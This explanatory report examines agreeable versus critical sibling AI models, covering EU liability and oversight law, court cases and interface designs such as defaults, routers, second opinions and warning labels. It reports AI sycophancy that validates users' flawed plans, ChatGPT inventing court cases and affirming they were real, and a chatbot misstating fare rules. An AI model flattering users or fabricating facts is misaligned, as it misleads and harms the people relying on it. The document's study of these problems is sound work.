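Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, as psychologists do. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

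These rules would make it difficult for a provider to sell a high-risk system that encourages overreliance and then leave the problem entirely to the doctors, though they don't specify which of two sibling models a hospital should choose. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), however, argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't properly address how design and working conditions cause it. The Pakistani trial gives another reason to doubt how well the rules will work, since its doctors followed planted errors despite their training.

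The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cobalt, the first duties to apply cover uses such as recruitment, credit checks and education. The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| **Supporting AI literacy among staff** | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
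| **Telling people that they are dealing with an AI** | Since 2 August 2026 |
| **Oversight and deployers' duties: listed high-risk uses** | From 2 December 2027 |
| **Oversight and deployers' duties: AI in regulated products, such as medical devices** | From 2 August 2028 |
| **New product liability rules** | To products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |

The literacy duty covers a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf. Under its new wording, companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. The duty doesn't require a provider to teach customers which of its models is more critical. Checking a commercial lease isn't on the list of high-risk uses either, so Article 14 wouldn't protect the baker even in 2028.

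#### The new rules on defective products

Compensation is mostly a matter for other laws, including the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules from 1985. So two models in the same menu could fall under different laws if one is released this autumn and the other next spring.

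The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that people use only for work and data that they use for work. It doesn't cover the baker's rent, so she would need another legal basis for a claim, such as her contract with the AI company.

Suppose instead that a man tells a chatbot that he feels well and plans to stop taking his heart medicine. The agreeable model congratulates him, although the critical one would have urged him to call his doctor first. He stops taking it and has a heart attack. The directive covers this kind of harm, but the company could dispute whether a product caused it. The directive's preamble treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it as an online service, and treats a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer. But information isn't a product, so the company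 could argue that he relied on bad information. He could argue that the fault lay in software that agrees too readily. Courts haven't yet had to decide between these arguments under the new rules.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider factors including how the company presented it, how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. They can't call a product defective solely because a better one exists, so the man can't win just by showing that the more critical model would have given him better advice. But he can use that model's reply as part of his case, for example to show that the company knew how to avoid the problem.

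The directive also reduces the advantage the company gets from holding the data. If the man presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it has, which might include tests comparing the two models. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can make a similar presumption if the man shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

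The user's choice is relevant under Article 13, which allows a court to reduce or remove the company's liability if the injured person was also at fault. The preamble gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A user who ignored a clear message to switch models for medical questions would seem similar. Fault is much harder to see in someone who left the default on, or who picked a "Friendly" style without any hint that it might affect medical advice.

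Under the same article, however, a company's liability doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. If a doctor chose the more agreeable model, and a defect in that model injured a patient, the company couldn't use the doctor's choice to reduce what it owed the patient. Depending on national law, it might later recover some of the money from the hospital. In New York, by contrast, the bus company's decision excused the manufacturer even though the injured driver had no say in it.

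Companies can't avoid these rules through their terms of service. A checkbox labeled "I accept responsibility for choosing this model" would have no effect on a claim under the directive, but a clear explanation next to it could be evidence about whether the user was at fault.

### Professionals and users in court

Professional advisers have duties that don't depend on which model they choose. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT and then stood by them when challenged. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and its answer was yes. Like the baker, he had asked for a check, but his duty to the court was to look up the case himself.

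Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. That could make the choice of sibling relevant, because a lawyer who knows a model tends to agree with her has more reason to check its work. Choosing the critical sibling would be some evidence of care, but it wouldn't replace reading the lease. If the baker's lawyer approves a lease because an agreeable model did, the baker can complain about the lawyer, whether or not the AI company is also responsible.

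No published ruling appears to have depended on which of two sibling models a user chose, but defendants have blamed users for how they used a chatbot. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with GPT-4o, sued OpenAI. They alleged, among other things, that the company had designed the model to be too validating. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. It noted that its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred users from bypassing its safeguards, and it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

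That was a company's argument at the start of a case, not a court's finding. It also concerned how he used the model, not his choice of it over another. But a company could extend the argument to a menu of models by saying that a user in distress had ignored a safer option. That would be a poor argument if the company knew that people in distress were unlikely to look for a safer option.

A smaller case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went the other way. A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly told him he could apply after his trip. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that he could have found it there. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages. It saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another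 wasn't.

The baker could say much the same about two models on one menu. Her case would be harder because Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, which the airline had to get right, while hers gave an opinion on a lease that somebody else had written.

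## Which interface designs bring criticism to the people who need it?

The baker may have trouble recovering her losses, so she needs to hear about the missing exit clause before she signs. Whether she does depends partly on how the company arranges its models. It could list both models in a menu, or make the critical one the default and let her switch. It could offer a critical review when she uploads a lease, or add the critical model's opinion below every reply from the agreeable one. Or a router could send her message to the critical model without asking her.

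These designs differ in how many flawed plans reach the critical sibling. Suppose users bring 200 flawed plans, and the critical sibling catches 60% of the flaws in the plans it reads, while the agreeable one catches 20%. If a share s of the plans reaches the critical sibling, the number of flaws caught is

200 × (0.2 + 0.4s).

| Design | Who decides, and when | Share reaching the critical sibling | Flaws caught | Flaws corrected if users heed half |
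|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Menu with an agreeable default** | The user, in advance | 10% | 48 | 24 |
| **Critical default with an opt-out** | The company, unless the user switches | 80% | 104 | 52 |
| **Offer at a big decision** | Software picks the moment, the user accepts or declines | 35% | 68 | 34 |
| **Automatic second opinion** | The company, after each first reply | 100% | 120 | 60 |
| **Router** | Software, message by message | 70% | 96 | 48 |

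With the menu, 10% of users choose the critical model, so it catches 12 flaws in 20 plans and the agreeable model catches 36 in 180. If the critical model is the default and 80% of users keep it, it catches 96 flaws in 160 plans and the agreeable model catches 8 in 40. All the shares are invented. The shares for the offer and the router assume that software recognizes 70% of the plans that matter and that half of users accept the offer.

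A critical default also produces more false objections. Suppose the 200 flawed plans come with 800 sound ones, and the critical sibling objects to sound plans 30 percentage points more often than the agreeable one. Compared with giving everyone the agreeable sibling, the menu adds 8 valid objections and 24 false ones, and the critical default adds 64 valid and 192 false. Both add three false objections for each valid one, but most people who get a false objection from the default never asked for criticism.

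### Why the gap widens when careful users opt in

The people who choose a critical model may be the ones who already check things carefully. Suppose 20 of the 200 flawed plans belong to careful users, who find three quarters of the flaws that a model misses, and the other 180 belong to users who find none. Switching a careful user to the critical model then prevents only 0.1 mistakes on average, because she would have found most of the extra flaws herself, while switching any other user prevents 0.4.

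A critical default that 80% of each group keeps prevents 59.2 mistakes. If the 20 people who opt in through the menu are a random mix, the menu prevents 7.4 mistakes. The default then prevents about 52 more, or eight times as many. If the 20 are exactly the careful users, the menu prevents only 2, and the default prevents about 57 more, or about 30 times as many.

Careful users may also act on objections more often than people who never asked for them, which would favour the menu. But the default adds eight times as many valid objections as the menu. It would therefore do as well if its users acted on one in eight, even if people who opted in acted on every objection and would have found none of the flaws on their own.

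### Do people keep a default?

In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely between studies. By a standard conversion, an effect of that size would raise the critical sibling's share from 10% to only about 28%. The critical default would then catch 62 of the 200 flaws rather than 104.

Chatbot defaults may be stickier than average, since very few people picked a reasoning model from ChatGPT's old menu. But the people who kept the default may well have liked it. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* were less satisfied with the objective version than with the baseline and trusted it less, so a critical default might lose more users, either to the same company's more agreeable model or to another company. It would still catch more flaws than the menu unless it lost at least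 90% of its users.

A company might stop automatically switching users to reasoning models if the switching makes people use its product less. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that this switching brought more free users to reasoning models but reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because they preferred speed to better answers. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI ended the switching on 11 December 2025 for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers kept it.

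OpenAI said in its release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, that it made the change "to maximise choice". Free users could still select the reasoning model from a menu, but few had done so before the router existed. These users were avoiding a delay rather than criticism, but a critical default that reduced daily use would put the same pressure on a company.

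### Making people think before they accept

A company could also keep the same model and change what users have to do before they act on its advice. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision. Hospital checklists are an example.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these steps with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

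| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| **Correct overall** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people without an AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, we can infer from the rounded averages that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. This suggests that the steps replaced some overreliance with underreliance.

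People tended to resist wrong suggestions best in the designs they liked and trusted least, though the dislike was mild. When people rated how much they wanted to use the system frequently, the average on a five-point scale was 3.62 with a forcing step and 3.78 without one, and the difference was not significant.

The forcing steps may also give the most help to the people who need it least, those who enjoy demanding thought. Among them, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient alone, so the evidence that the steps help one group more is mixed.

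Asking users to decide before they see the AI's answer doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because the baker has already decided that she likes the lease and tells the model so. A closer equivalent might be for the interface to ask her to list what could go wrong before it shows the reply.

A newer experiment with a language model is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the tasks contained a planted mistake. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

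People asked to look for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people asked what-if questions accepted it most often. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, which got no prompt. After the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for people's traits, looking for assumptions was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but their results support this only in comparison with the what-if questions, not with no prompt. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

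The model can also criticize its own suggestions. *It makes you think* (2025) tested "provocations", which are short AI-written texts that criticize the AI's suggestions and offer alternatives, with 24 people who were drawing up shortlists. The provocations prompted participants to question both the suggestions and their own thinking. How people experienced a provocation depended on the urgency and importance of the task, their expertise, whether they could act on the criticism, and how responsible they felt for the result. The evidence is qualitative, so it doesn't show whether the shortlists improved. It does suggest that criticism the baker can act on, such as "ask for an option to leave after two years", would be more useful than "consider whether this lease is right for you".

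### Second opinions and devil's advocates

An automatic second opinion would reach the baker even if she saw no reason to ask for one. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, 428 people judged whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer for each review, and five of those answers were wrong. Three of the four groups also saw another person's answer.

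Second opinions reduced overreliance by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations but raised underreliance by 0.14 to 0.22. Accuracy didn't change significantly. The fall in overreliance was larger, but it helped only on the five reviews where the AI was wrong, while the rise in underreliance did harm on the 15 where the AI was right. When the second opinion disagreed with the AI, people relied on the AI less whether or not it was right.

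Some of the second opinions were also poor. In one group, they disagreed with the AI on 70% of the reviews. The AI was wrong on only 25%, and each review had only two possible answers, so the second opinions must have been wrong on at least 45%. They also came without reasons, so people judging the reviews could only compare one verdict with another. The baker, by contrast, can reread the termination clause if the critical sibling quotes it.

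In the second experiment, with 516 people, the results were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. A company could therefore expect much the same trade-off if it used another of its own models to give the second opinion.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion instead of always seeing one. Among those who requested at least one, overreliance fell without a detectable rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues compared this group with similar participants who had no second opinions, but people who ask may differ in ways the comparison didn't account for. Across all participants, including those who never asked, the trade-off was much the same as before. A request button also has the same weakness as a menu, because a baker who is sure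 about her lease won't press it.

A devil's advocate is a second opinion that always argues against the current favourite. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes one for groups choosing between job applicants. The language model must identify the group's favourite, pick a strong rival and give reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. Its instructions forbid making up facts about the applicants or claiming that some qualities matter more than others. Such rules are useful because a model that must always object will sometimes have no sound objection.

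*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) found that an AI devil's advocate could make junior members of a group feel less isolated. One said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to save the energy and decide without the AI. The paper hypothesizes that moderate challenge could improve decisions and keep people satisfied, while too much would tire them until they stopped using the tool. The baker decides alone, so she would gain little from the social support, but a business partner with doubts about the lease might find it easier to speak up.

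### Warning people about sycophancy

A warning label is cheaper than a second model and doesn't restrict users' choices. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three labels with 2,610 people. Participants discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. A control group saw no label, and the others saw one of the three in a banner throughout the chat. The first label stated only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

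Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people remained about as sure that they were in the right, and about as willing to apologize or make amends. The stronger warnings' effects on feeling in the right were only 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. A small benefit is still possible, since the uncertainty intervals extend to about 0.2.

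Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings change people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood. The warnings did not change that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot can mislead users but doubt that it is misleading them personally. The researchers worry that labels could give a false sense of protection. The concern matters in practice because lawmakers in the United States have considered such warnings, and the simplest disclosure was the one with no measurable effect.

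Labels might be more useful on a menu of models. Participants in this experiment had no other model to switch to, so being less inclined to return couldn't lead them to a critical one. If the baker saw the warning next to the agreeable model's name, with the critical model one click away, the same small loss of trust might change her choice, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Rewriting what the user typed

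The baker writes that she is happy with the plan, which may make the reply more agreeable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models are far less sycophantic when responding to questions than to statements. Its researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements. Some were plain claims, some began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the view to "the user". Sycophancy was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

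The remedy is to turn the statement into a question before the model answers. For example, "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" becomes "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" In the one-step version, a single model rewrites the message and then answers. In the two-step version, one model writes the question and a second model answers it without seeing the user's original words.

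Both versions worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The estimates below are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not percentages, and lower means less sycophantic.

| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| **The model answered it as written** | 1.13 |
| **The model was told not to be sycophantic** | 0.51 |
| **One model rewrote it as a question and answered** | 0.16 |
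| **A separate model rewrote it first** | −0.55 |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction, so the benefit comes mainly from asking a question rather than from hiding whose view it is.

Rewriting users' statements as questions would suit people who don't know they need criticism, because they don't have to choose anything. A company can put an instruction to do this in the model's hidden instructions, and users can also do it themselves. Instead of saying that she is happy with the lease, the baker could ask, "Is this lease a sound choice for a shop with this budget?"

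The evidence has limits. The replies weren't very sycophantic to begin with (the median score was 1 out of 15), and two of the three models tested also graded them. The researchers didn't check whether answers stay accurate when questions are rewritten, or how users react to the rewriting. Rewriting a question can lose information, such as the baker's reason for accepting a high rent on a busy street. AISI also notes that some people legitimately want reassurance.

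A plain instruction against sycophancy also has unpredictable effects on other models. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models and found that the instruction made Llama agree with users more. It made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrect, disagreeing with users more than they would have without it. *Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge disputes in which one party was the user. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 became biased against the user, while a small Qwen model still overwhelmingly sided with the user. A company that used such an instruction to create a more critical version of its model might mostly be adding false objections.

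### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI has tried overriding users' choice of model to protect them. On 2 September 2025, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Many of the people affected had chosen GPT-4o, which AISI found to be more sycophantic than GPT-5, though OpenAI didn't present the change as a way to get more pushback.

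When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, many users objected to its router, the software that chose a model for them, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them, according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI then restored GPT-4o, let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, and let them see which model had answered by hovering over a button, The Decoder reported.

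In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some of their messages with a model they hadn't selected. lex-au traced these replies to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that the company was testing a safety router. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Turley said the router might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if users asked.

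That assurance was weaker than it sounded because a model can be mistaken about its own identity. OpenAI acknowledged this in a help page quoted in a forum thread started by Diana (2025), *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, and told users to rely on the "Used GPT-5" note under the reply. One person in the thread complained that the mobile app didn't show the switch, and that on a computer it appeared only when the user hovered over a tiny icon.

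Subscribers objected that they were paying for a choice of model that OpenAI could override, and that they couldn't turn the router off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose a model to suit their own tolerance for risk. According to The Decoder, the router also redirected harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's own personality, and critics found it patronizing. Some people in the forum suspected, without proof, that the real aim was to save money. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* notes that others welcomed the safeguards.

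Even an accurate router would switch many people who were in no danger. Suppose 1% of messages show acute distress, and the router correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it would switch 90 correctly and 495 by mistake. Most people who noticed a switch would then have good reason to think it unnecessary, even if the router worked as OpenAI intended.

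OpenAI soon moved much of the protection into the default model. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, the quick version that most people used, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It also began sending sensitive parts of conversations to that model, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*. OpenAI said Instant now handled these messages as well as the reasoning model did, as quoted in Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*.

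OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated default model with the August version. On a test of replies to people who might be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, the share that met OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 93%. On a test about emotional dependence on ChatGPT, it rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI built both tests from cases that its models had handled badly, so the August figures don't describe ordinary conversations. But the update shows that a company can substantially improve its default model within weeks, and that people who use it can benefit without being switched to another model.

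GPT-5 could answer a sensitive message even when the user had selected GPT-4o. This conflict with the user's choice became much less important in February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI has also developed "safety summaries," short temporary notes that let ChatGPT consider earlier warning signs in a later conversation. OpenAI says it uses them only for serious safety concerns. They make dangerous messages easier to recognize, but they also require the company to keep sensitive information about the user.

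### Protection, autonomy and disclosure

The case for overriding a user's choice is strongest when the user is in acute distress, because they may be unable to look for a safer model and a bad reply could contribute to a death. The baker, by contrast, has until Friday to think, is risking mostly her own money, and may know something about the shop that justifies the risk.

For decisions like hers, a critical default with an opt-out provides most of the protection of mandatory criticism and restricts her freedom much less. In the worked example, sending every plan to the critical sibling catches 120 flaws, and the default catches 104. Forcing criticism on the 20% who opted out would catch only 16 more, and some of those people will have a lawyer or another good reason for declining it. The comparison depends on people keeping the default. If only 28% kept it, the company would have to force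 criticism on most of its users to catch the other 58 flaws.

How long an opt-out lasts also matters, because a user who turns criticism off while naming her cakes may forget to turn it back on before she uploads a lease. The company could limit the opt-out to one conversation, or ask whether she wants criticism when she shares a contract. Repeated questions would annoy people, who might learn to dismiss them as hospital staff do with unhelpful alerts, so the software would have to ask only about decisions that are hard to reverse.

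When a router switches models, a visible note could name the model that answered, give the reason for the switch and include a button for getting a reply from the model the user had chosen. This would let users notice when the router has sent them to the wrong model and learn how far to trust each one. The baker could still use the button to get the approval she wanted, but she would see the objection first. Disclosure doesn't replace protection, though, since warnings about sycophancy hardly changed what people concluded from a chat.

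Users have just as much reason to know when a company moves them to a less critical model. OpenAI put a note under replies when its safety router had switched models. But when OpenAI stopped sending free users' harder questions to a reasoning model, it officially announced the change only in its release notes, according to Croma. A company could replace its critical model with its agreeable one with as little notice.
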